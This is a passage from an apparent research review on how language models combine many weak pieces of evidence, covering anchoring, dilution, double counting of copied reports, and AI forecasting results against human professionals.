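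Yehudai and colleagues allow the network a feed-forward part and ask how large it must be to count tokens. If the network's internal vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are distinct tokens, each kind of token can have its own dimension, and one layer can count them all. With fewer dimensions, a network can count a token's k copies by giving each 1/k of the attention and then converting 1/k into k. The feed-forward part needed for this conversion grows in proportion to the length of the text. They also prove that in deeper networks whose weights stay within fixed limits, the worst-case error grows with the length of the text.

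These proofs concern exact counts of identical tokens, whereas clues in a document differ in wording and strength. That variety could make pooling clues harder than counting tokens. But pooling could also be easier, because a deep network can first reduce each clue to something like "slightly suspicious" and then count only a few kinds. The proofs don't establish which effect is stronger. They also describe what a network can do in a single pass, before it has written anything down.

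### Small networks that match Bayes' rule

Networks built on averages can still learn to update correctly. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on problems with known posteriors. In one problem, a hidden state switched at random among five possibilities, and each state produced visible symbols with certain probabilities. These probabilities were new in every sequence, so the network couldn't memorise the answers. The network trained on sequences of 20 symbols, after which its uncertainty about the answer differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.029 bits for sequences of 50. Another transformer of almost the same size, trained for a comparison with other designs, had an error of 0.049 bits, so the precision depends heavily on the set-up.

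The second problem was a secret code that assigns a different output to each of 20 inputs. Each pair shown to the network rules out one output for the remaining inputs. After 18 pairs, two outputs are left, and each should get a probability of 50%. The network's error here was about 0.003 bits.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra also examined how the networks do this. Attention in the first layer sets up a roughly separate direction for each hypothesis, although the evidence for this is modest, since the average similarity between the directions was 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random directions. In later layers, attention narrows to the hypotheses that still fit the evidence, and the final representations lie along a curve ordered by how much uncertainty remains. The feed-forward parts seemed to do most of the numerical updating, while attention mainly brought together the information they needed,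 so the fact that attention forms an average doesn't limit what the whole network can calculate.

However, neither problem requires adding up many pieces of weak evidence. In the first, the hidden state keeps changing, so old symbols soon stop mattering. In the second, each pair rules out an output with certainty. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra claim exact inference only for these two kinds of problem. They also tested a task closer to pooling, in which a network estimates three unknown numbers from noisy observations. The network came close to the exact answer, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.034, but it had only six observations to combine. Each network was also trained on the task it was tested on, unlike a general-purpose model that reads a fraud file.

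### Keeping a written tally

A model that writes intermediate steps can build up a total instead of producing it in a single pass. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered up to 20 similar records through a text and asked open models how many there were. In texts of only 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of models that answered immediately was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. Across all combinations of text length and number of records, reasoning before answering raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

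Without reasoning, the two models that Shan and colleagues examined closely spread their attention over all the records at once. With reasoning, they listed the records and attended to them one at a time. They kept track of their progress internally, even without numbering the list. When Shan and colleagues copied the internal state from a later point in the list to an earlier one, Qwen3 8B skipped ahead to the matching record in 24 of 30 trials. Once the list was complete, the model no longer needed the original text. Erasing its internal representation of the records left its accuracy at 97%, while erasing that of the list reduced it to 1%.

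Even a low error rate makes long counts unreliable, however. If a model has a 1% chance of missing each record, it counts 20 records correctly 82% of the time, but 200 records only 13% of the time. Misses are also more likely in longer texts. With 5 records, Gemma 4 E4B with reasoning was right every time at 1,000 tokens, but only 43% of the time at 20,000. Most judgements don't need an exact count, since a model that misses 2 of 200 weak clues is still close to the right log-odds.

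Keeping a written tally also uses up tokens. In *LEAPS*, a Qwen 3.5 model tracked the cup swaps one by one and ran out of tokens after more than 800 steps. Raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped the models in that study, but raising it again to 32,000 did not. On Oolong's synthetic questions, more reasoning effort helped GPT-5-nano only up to about 64K tokens.

Yehudai and colleagues recommend using code to do the counting. But a model still has to read and rate every clue, whether in one pass or in separate parts, before a program can add up the ratings.

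## Do a few striking items outweigh many faint ones?

A model can find all 200 clues in a bank's file and still base its verdict on one of them, such as a payment to a known criminal. Whether this is a mistake depends on how strong the clues are. In the earlier example, the payment should outweigh seven faint clues, but not eight. To prove that a model neglects faint evidence, an experiment has to show that a striking item moves the answer more than its likelihood ratio justifies.

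Psychologists have found three relevant effects in people. Anchoring pulls people's estimates towards a number they have just seen. Dilution occurs when irrelevant items, those with a likelihood ratio of 1, weaken a sound conclusion. It works against striking items, because a mass of bland detail reduces the influence of a strong clue. People also confuse strength with weight, judging a sample by how extreme it is and neglecting how large it is. ("Weight" here means sample size, not the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.)

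### Numbers that pull an estimate

To measure anchoring, researchers ask for instance whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They repeat this with a much higher or lower number and calculate

anchoring index = (median answer after high number − median answer after low number) / (high number − low number)

The index is 0 if the numbers have no effect on the answers and 1 if the answers move as far as the numbers do. In people it is typically between 0.4 and 0.6. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, all now old, on 60 such questions. The average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B.

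A high index isn't necessarily an error. Someone who asks about 2,500 fjords has probably picked a plausible number, so the number is weak evidence. Suppose that a model's own guess is typically off by s and the number in the question by t. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the number a weight of

s² / (s² + t²)

and an ideal reasoner's anchoring index equals this weight. With s = 500 and t = 1,000 it is 0.2. It approaches 0 for a model that knows the answer and 1 for a model that knows nothing.

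The index of gpt-oss-120B fits this formula at both ends. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median of exactly 0 for general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, where the number in the prompt was the only information available. Only questions that a model half knows could separate bias from sensible use of a hint. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that confident models can resist anchors even when the models are wrong, while unsure models follow anchors even when their own answers are accurate. This suggests that models weigh the number against their own confidence, but that their confidence doesn't always match their accuracy.

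Random numbers are a cleaner test because they should have no weight. Huang and colleagues put a sentence containing a random number, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114, before 40 questions like how much a pelican weighs. The answers shifted substantially on 67.5% of the questions for Llama 3.2 1B, 13% for GPT-4o and 5% for Qwen3 235B in reasoning mode. These shifts are errors whatever the model knows. However, the test counted any consistent shift, including shifts away from the random number.

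*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) describes a stricter design with 50 factual questions. The prompt attributes the same number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. A sound reasoner would ignore the number from the generator, and would give the number from the reference source more weight the less it already knew about the answer.

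Studies disagree on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. The two reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' comparison showed the least anchoring overall, but they were also among the most capable models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a fairer comparison by switching reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and by pairing two other reasoning models with siblings that don't reason. The models chose options on a scale in five management decisions, with and without an anchor. The anchor moved the choice by 16% of the scale's length on average, and more reasoning did not reduce this. Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced the shift by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. However, the study tested only five decisions, and Claude averaged at most 620 tokens of reasoning and GPT-5.1 only about 118, so longer reasoning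 might still help.

A verdict can also act as an anchor. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), models checked code for security flaws after reading a claim that it was safe or vulnerable. In Java code, explicit verdicts shifted the results by 15 points on average, and softer hints by 10. Explicit verdicts swayed models most on flaws that take reasoning to detect and least on flaws they could recognise from a pattern, so anchoring again seems stronger when a model has less to rely on. Trusting an earlier verdict is sensible when it comes from a competent reviewer, but it becomes dangerous when the code's author wrote it.

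### Irrelevant details

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect in 1981. In one of their experiments, social-work students judged how likely various men were to have abused a child. A disturbing detail about a man influenced their judgments less when the description also mentioned, for example, that he fixed up cars in his spare time.

Averaging would produce this effect. The payment to a criminal raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 17%, and nine irrelevant facts about the customer should leave it there. A reader who averages the ten items would instead put it at only 1.3%. People have a partial excuse for averaging, because a listener may reasonably assume that a speaker who moves on to someone's hobbies has nothing worse to report, but that assumption isn't reasonable when software has compiled the file automatically.

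Something similar happens when models judge whether a medical case contains enough information to determine the answer. In *When to Stop Asking* (2026), adding irrelevant text made all five models more likely to call a case undeterminable when they answered without reasoning. This is an error, because extra text can't remove information already there. Reasoning greatly reduced the effect, but it remained statistically significant in some settings, including those with Claude Opus 4.5. But the study measured judgements about whether the information was sufficient, and a model could get those wrong without changing its probability for the diagnosis.

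Other experiments show that irrelevant text can affect models' results, but not that it weakens their conclusions. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted either irrelevant text or a repeated finding into medical cases. Neither added new information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), filler sentences among the facts of legal cases changed the ranking of three OpenAI models. To demonstrate dilution, a study would have to show that probabilities move back towards the prior as the amount of filler increases.

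### Four red balls out of five

Two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and the rest are another. One person draws 5 balls, of which 4 are red, and another draws 20, of which 12 are red. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that most people choose the first sample as better evidence that most of the balls in the urn are red, because its proportion of red balls is higher.

The second is in fact twice as strong. Each red ball has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each white ball a ratio of 1/2, so a white ball cancels a red one. The first sample has a surplus of three red balls, which gives a ratio of 2³ = 8, and the second has a surplus of four, which gives 16. For n balls of which a fraction f are red,

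log likelihood ratio = n × (2f − 1) × ln 2

Here f determines the strength of the sample and n is its weight. A large sample that leans only slightly to one side can therefore be better evidence than a small, lopsided one.

In one experiment in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Griffin and Tversky asked people to judge which way a coin was biased, telling them that it landed on one side 60% of the time. Each spin has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as one of the faint fraud clues. Three heads in 3 spins and 18 heads in 33 both justify 77% confidence that the coin favors heads, but people were much more confident after the short run. Griffin and Tversky concluded that people start from the strength of the evidence and adjust too little for its weight.

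The smallest models that Li and colleagues tested with coins made a similar mistake when they mostly ignored the number of tosses in a summary. Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite error. When the number of tosses in the summary rose eightfold, from 8 to 64, the weight the model gave the summary rose fifteenfold. Sixteen new tosses also moved the estimates about twice as far when the prompt gave their totals as when it listed them one by one. The evidence was identical, so this is faulty pooling. With reasoning, the old tosses had close to the correct weight.

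Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested how models combine many small items when none stands out. They showed seven models one letter per message, typically 40 in total, and then asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The more common letter appeared only about four more times than the other. Without reasoning, the answers depended mainly on the last few letters and were generally no better than guesses. With reasoning, all positions counted nearly equally, because the models went back over the letters and wrote down counts. They reasoned at greater length when there were more letters. Over ten games with feedback, the answers without reasoning got worse, while the models became more confident. Adding irrelevant letters did not make the answers worse, which counts slightly against dilution, though the answers without reasoning were already close to guesses.

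Models can also give too much weight to the number of items. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence, either as one record or divided into four. Dividing a single document raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. The division added no evidence, so this was a mistake, though an understandable one, since a reader might take four records for four sources.

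### What makes a document convincing

An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), gave models conflicting paragraphs and looked for features that predicted which would prevail. Similarity to the question was a good predictor for every model except GPT-4, while readability and variety of vocabulary were not. Favouring similar paragraphs is reasonable up to a point, because a paragraph on the right topic is more likely to contain the answer, but a relevant paragraph can still come from an unreliable source. *MillStone* (2025) objects that the wording of the study's prompts may have strongly influenced the models' answers.

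Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, directly tested how a source's reliability influences models' answers. Two sources contradicted each other. One had been right in 7 of its last 8 reports, and the other in 4 of 8, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no question. The researchers then swapped the track records and measured how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose an answer when its source had the better record. They separately varied which report came first. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

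| Model | Identifies the more reliable source | Effect of swapping track records | Size of order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |

If everything else is balanced, the better track record should decide every case, as it did for GPT-6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues did not define a correct answer for these conflicts, so a low score in the third column may partly reflect attention to other details. The results in the last column are harder to justify, because the order of the reports carried no information.

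Qwen3.5-27B almost always identified the more reliable source when asked, but this hardly affected its decision. Restating the facts about the sources raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26, and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found a similar gap when models compared two things by a numerical property, such as size. Superficial cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the numbers those models had given did, while larger models relied more on the numbers.

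Models are also poor at identifying which evidence most affects their answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B about nine web documents per controversial question and asked which one would change its decision most if removed. The model named the right document in only 26% of cases. When four models received only documents that contradicted their initial answers, those that switched did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents. Most of the documents were weak, so the models seem to switch readily rather than accumulate evidence carefully, although one good document can be enough when a model is nearly undecided.

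### One strong clue against many weak ones

Feng and colleagues ran a test closer to this question, using medical diagnosis. A model receives about 26 findings from a case report, one at a time. After each, it either waits or gives a final diagnosis from a list of ten. In 318 cases, the researchers added a finding that pointed either weakly or strongly to a wrong diagnosis. The strong version reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one.

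This alone doesn't show an error, because stronger evidence should have a larger effect. Stronger evidence of an error is that the misleading finding still shifted beliefs when it arrived after the other findings had ruled out every diagnosis but the right one. However, three AI models judged when the other diagnoses had been ruled out, and a new finding that contradicts earlier ones can be a good reason to doubt them.

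Surprisingly, seven models in reasoning mode gave a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 94% to 99.7% of cases, compared with 25% to 99% without reasoning. Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 59% to 14% with reasoning. A model that gives its diagnosis early can't use later evidence, however well it combines what it has seen.

No study appears to vary the number and strength of items independently. Naphade's collection labels 15,058 documents as strong, medium or weak, but the experiments did not use these labels because they were too subjective. A better experiment would set one strong clue against a growing number of weak ones, using clues whose likelihood ratios are known from real frequencies. The table shows what four rules predict, starting from a 50% probability of fraud, when one clue favours fraud by a factor of 20 and several others each count against it by a factor of 1.5.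 *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes counting, which psychologists call tallying, as a rule that ignores each clue's strength.

| Weak clues against fraud | Adding | Averaging | Taking the strongest | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 79% | 95% | tie |
| 4 | 80% | 57% | 95% | no fraud |
| 8 | 44% | 49% | 95% | no fraud |
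| 16 | 3% | 45% | 95% | no fraud |

The experiment would have to ask for probabilities, because a yes-or-no answer wouldn't distinguish a model that adds the evidence from one that averages it. Both would switch to "no fraud" at the eighth weak clue. The experiment should also present every clue in a plain and a vivid wording with the same likelihood ratio, and shuffle the order of the clues. If the model's probability of fraud stayed near 95% with the vivid wording of the strong clue but fell to 3% with the plain wording, the model would be responding to how striking the clue is rather than to its strength.

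## Do models count copies as separate evidence?

A striking clue often appears several times in a file. The payment to a known criminal may turn up in the bank's automatic alert, in an analyst's note about the alert and in an email that quotes the note. All three records come from one observation. Once you have read the alert, the note and the email have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would exist whether or not the customer is a fraudster. A model that counts the payment's ratio of 20 three times raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 99%, instead of the correct 17%.

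Exact copies are easier to handle than reports that overlap only in part, which are more common. If two journalists interview the same witness and each misremembers something different, the second report adds some evidence, but less than a report from a new witness would.

### What ten related reports are worth

Suppose that k reports estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of the k reports then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, while the average of n independent reports has one of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the k related ones are worth:

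n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Shao and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler for this result, which assumes normally distributed errors. Ten reports are worth ten independent ones if their errors are unrelated, and only one if their errors are identical. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors, ten reports are worth 5.3 independent ones, and with 0.3 they are worth 2.7. However many reports are collected, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand reports are worth fewer than 3.4. The same limit applies to a panel of model judges that share mistakes.

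The formula uses the correlation between errors, so reports that agree because they are all correct don't count as related. Applied as a rough guide to the ten fraud clues, it gives 8% for a correlation of 0.1 and 3% for 0.3, compared with 37% if correlation is ignored. Someone reading the file would hardly notice a correlation of 0.1, but ignoring it makes the answer more than four times too high.

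Yes-or-no reports follow the same pattern. Suppose six reports are all "yes", each is right 65% of the time, and the prior is 50%. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. If the six are independent, the odds are 1.86⁶ = 41 to 1, a probability of 98%. If they are copies of two original reports, the odds are 1.86² = 3.4 to 1, a probability of 78%.

### Six reports from two sources

Shao and colleagues tested double counting with sets of six reports. The truth is a hidden "yes" or "no", with a prior of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each hold a value that is right with probability a, and each source issues three reports. Each report flips its source's value with probability e. They chose a and e so that a single report is right 65% of the time in every condition. They varied only δ, the correlation between two reports from one source in whether they are correct.

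At δ = 0, the source is always right, and each report can be wrong independently of the others. At δ = 1, the reports always match the source, which is wrong 35% of the time, so they are all wrong together. At δ = 0.3 and 0.6, both kinds of error occur.

To find the exact posterior, you average over the value that the source might hold. For three reports from one source that all say "yes",

P(three "yes" | truth is "yes") = a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³

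P(three "yes" | truth is "no") = (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³

At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so the three reports together have a likelihood ratio of 0.387 / 0.135 = 2.87. One report has a ratio of 1.86, and three independent reports have a ratio of 6.4. For each level of δ, the table gives the value of three agreeing reports, the value from the bell-curve formula with ρ = δ, and the probability that six agreeing reports justify from an even prior.

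| δ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Bell-curve formula | Six agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 78% |

When three reports split two to one, they are worth exactly one report at any level of dependence below 1. At a level of 1, the reports can't split. The level of dependence therefore matters only when all three agree.

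The researchers generated 2,976 cases, 744 per level, and gave the models everything needed for the calculation: the prior, the mechanism, the values of a, e and δ, and which reports shared a source. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

The two models without reasoning made opposite mistakes. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three agreeing reports from one source too much weight at every level. At δ = 1, where they are worth one report, it treated them as worth 2.9 on average, almost complete double counting. With that weight, six agreeing copies would justify 97% instead of 78%. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior, and in more than half the cases its answer equaled the prior. Two older open models also double counted. At δ = 1, Qwen2.5 32B gave three agreeing reports the weight of 3.4, and Gemma 3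 27B gave them the weight of 5.5, more than three independent reports would be worth.

Opus and Sol accounted for dependence between reports even when the wording differed. When Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of another, each model's answers differed by at most 0.06 percentage points between the two versions. Both models were less precise without the numbers. In a follow-up, the prompt described the dependence in words instead of giving a, e and δ, and Opus came within 0.1 points of the exact posterior in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. The other answers aren't errors, because the exact posterior can't be calculated from the description. Both models still gave agreeing reports relatively less weight when the description implied more dependence.

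### When "count each source once" backfires

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version in which the model should use only the earliest report from each source. This loses no information at δ = 1, but at δ = 0 it discards four of six independent reports. With six "yes" reports and an even prior, the correct answer at δ = 0 is 98%, but a model that follows the instruction answers 78%.

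The researchers measured error as the average squared distance between a model's probability and the exact one. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case, which raised their error at δ = 0 from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points. The table compares the error built into the rule with Haiku's error before and after the instruction.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
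|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the rule itself | 0.044 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Haiku without the instruction | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Haiku with the instruction | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

Haiku mostly followed the rule, so it made the rule's error instead of its own. This made its answers less accurate when the reports were nearly independent and more accurate when the reports were nearly copies.

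The instruction lowered Luna's error at δ = 0 from 0.079 to 0.065, even though Luna rarely followed the rule. Luna's original error came from largely ignoring the evidence, and the instruction moved its answers somewhat in the right direction. At the other levels of δ, the change could have been chance. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on what the model was doing wrong beforehand, which can't be determined by checking whether the model follows the instruction.

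Part of the rule's error comes from using each source's earliest report. When a source's reports split two to one, the earliest is in the minority a third of the time. A rule that uses each source's majority instead has an error of 0.019 at δ = 0, less than half that of the earliest-report rule. A vaguer note that only warned the models against over- and under-counting did almost no harm but helped little.

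### Reprints and split records

Real documents don't come with a stated correlation, and copies are often unmarked. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% nearly matched an article from another outlet. In a sample of the matches, news agencies accounted for fewer than half of the genuine copies. Many others came from newspapers with the same owner or from licensed content. The true share is probably higher, because in a test the search missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

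The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models had little evidence besides the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim as true. The note in the last column said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, three outlets, with note |
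|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates, so the figures measure the influence of the reports rather than a particular tendency to believe false claims. The two small models treated reprints as confirmation. Llama responded only to the number of outlets, since three copies from one outlet persuaded it no more than a single report. Neither model was simply counting, however, because ten copies persuaded both less often than three did.

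Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note, but it overcorrected. Three reprints of a story provide only as much evidence as the story itself, so the note should have brought acceptance back to about 64%, but acceptance fell to zero. When the model could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note. The words "one and the same wire story" may have led the model to treat the claim as doubtful rather than count the copies once.

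The way a text is divided can also change its weight. Liu and colleagues found that dividing one document into four records increased its influence on four small open models by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging 160 words from four separate sources into one record caused the reverse error, reducing their influence by 9 to 32 points. In seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, splitting 160 words into four records had a larger effect than expanding a single record from 40 words to 160.

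Liu and colleagues ruled out a simple formatting effect. In a control, both versions had six slots, identical headers and the same length, and differed only in how many slots were filled. The split version still had more influence in every comparison. If a bank fed case files to such a model, the software's limit on excerpt length would affect who comes under suspicion.

*Whose Facts Win?* gives a similar result for contradictory sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person or object. With one table on each side, the models tended to believe a government agency over a social-media user. Three changes to the user's side show what the models responded to:

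- Showing the same user's table twice shifted the models' probabilities by 30 percentage points on average and reversed the preference for the government.
- Showing the table twice under the names of two different users had almost the same effect, 34 points.
- Showing it once with both users' names above it had an effect of only 6 points.

Agreement from a second user may be new evidence, but the models responded mostly to a second copy from the same user, which is not. Telling them to assess the sources and disregard repetition weakened this effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

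Naphade showed models either distinct documents that contradicted their initial answer or paraphrases of one such document. Across four models, the paraphrases eventually changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. Naphade concludes that models favour repetition over independent support.

The data support a weaker conclusion. With only one or two documents, distinct ones changed Llama 3.1 70B's answer more often than paraphrases did, and paraphrases pulled ahead only with larger numbers of documents. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the questions had fewer than five distinct documents per side on average, while a document can be paraphrased any number of times. When Llama started with one document for each side, repetition had much less effect and distinct documents did better. Smaller models did not reliably show this improvement.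 Still, a model that counted paraphrases correctly would rarely change its answer after the first one, and all four models often did.

### Two papers from one clinical trial

A medical trial often produces a main report and several papers on subgroups, side effects or longer follow-up. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical studies, tells reviewers to link these papers and count them as one trial.

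*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the initial evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. In one task, a model had to pick the paper from an independent study. In another, it had to assess the claim and say whether the added paper was independent corroboration.

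GPT-5.5 picked the independent study in all ten attempts for each of three drugs. But in the assessment task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts per drug. The two tasks ran in separate chats, so the model could not see its earlier answer. It treated exact repeats as duplicates but missed the link between two papers with different titles and results.

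The error may partly reflect a loose reading of "independent corroboration", since a second paper is a separate publication. GPT-5.5 largely stopped making it when the prompt said to group papers by trial. In two further cases, false corroboration fell from four of five attempts to none, and the model still credited the separate trials. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the mistake every time. The evidence is thin, because the main comparison covered only three drugs and the grouping test two, and the repeated attempts show only that the model is consistent. A yes-or-no label also doesn't measure how much the extra paper raised the model's confidence. Some increase would be justified, because a longer follow-up contains new data from the same patients, like a report at one of the middle levels in Shao and colleagues' test.

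### Where the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues separated three changes that other studies often combine. Starting with one report of an observation, they first repeated the report, then had another speaker pass on the same observation, and finally had that speaker pass on a separate observation. Only the last change adds evidence. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the models' choices.

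| Model | Repeating the report | Another speaker, same observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

Most of these models responded far more to a separate observation than to repetition, the opposite of what Schuster and colleagues found. Opus 4.7 is a partial exception, because the two changes that added no evidence shifted its choices as much as the one that did. GPT-6 Sol apparently treated repetition as evidence against a claim, which is also an error, since repeating a report doesn't make it less true. Its response to separate observations was also unstable. In another part of the study, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, independence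 changed its choices by less than 1 point.

Improvement between model generations is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, because the two studies have no model in common and those that Zhang and colleagues tested are mostly newer. But the tasks also differ, and that can matter a great deal. Llama 3.2 3B was tested in both Schuster and colleagues' study and the one on news reprints. Repetition by a single source swayed it when it had to choose between two conflicting facts, but not when it had to call one claim true or false. Reasoning does not explain the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models without it. Missing labels do not explain it either, because Schuster and colleagues displayed the same username above both copies.

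GPT-5.4's good result also seems to conflict with GPT-5.5's failure on clinical trials. The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' prompts were more explicit, describing a messenger who adds no observation of their own. In the medical cases, the model had to work out from study details that a new paper with new results used data from the same patients, and then take this into account without a reminder.

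The studies are more consistent on the risk of overcorrecting. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests copies and model-written summaries alongside reports from independent sensors. According to Shao and colleagues, it found that statements about where documents came from can weaken the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. Near 50%, that is only 1 to 3 percentage points, but such losses can add up across many weak pieces of evidence. If each of the ten independent fraud clues lost 0.12, the probability of fraud would fall from 37% to 15%.

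## How well do models do on real tasks that turn on many clues?

A forecaster who estimates the chance of a ceasefire reads dozens of news reports, few of them decisive and many copied from one another. A physician with a puzzling patient has to combine symptoms and test results in much the same way. Neither is given likelihood ratios, so their tasks combine all the difficulties that the laboratory experiments separate. Yet the best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, and in a simulation one of them correctly diagnosed hard cases far more often than general physicians did. These successes need an explanation if models weigh evidence as badly as many of the experiments suggest.

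### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities of future events, runs two relevant contests. One is the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and has about fifty questions per season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, the first Cup an AI had won. With so few questions, luck matters a lot. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, still likens such results to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

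The second contest is stricter. Metaculus chooses ten professionals for their track records and ten bots for their results on a separate set of questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. If the event happens, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bots' probability of the event / professionals' probability of the event)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the two probabilities that it wouldn't. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for every season. The last column converts that average into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome.

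| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer result, on questions from May to August, is a statistical tie. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the data rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but either side could have a modest lead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

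The teams also worked under different conditions in the spring contest. The professionals had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of those three days, but could use the latest news.

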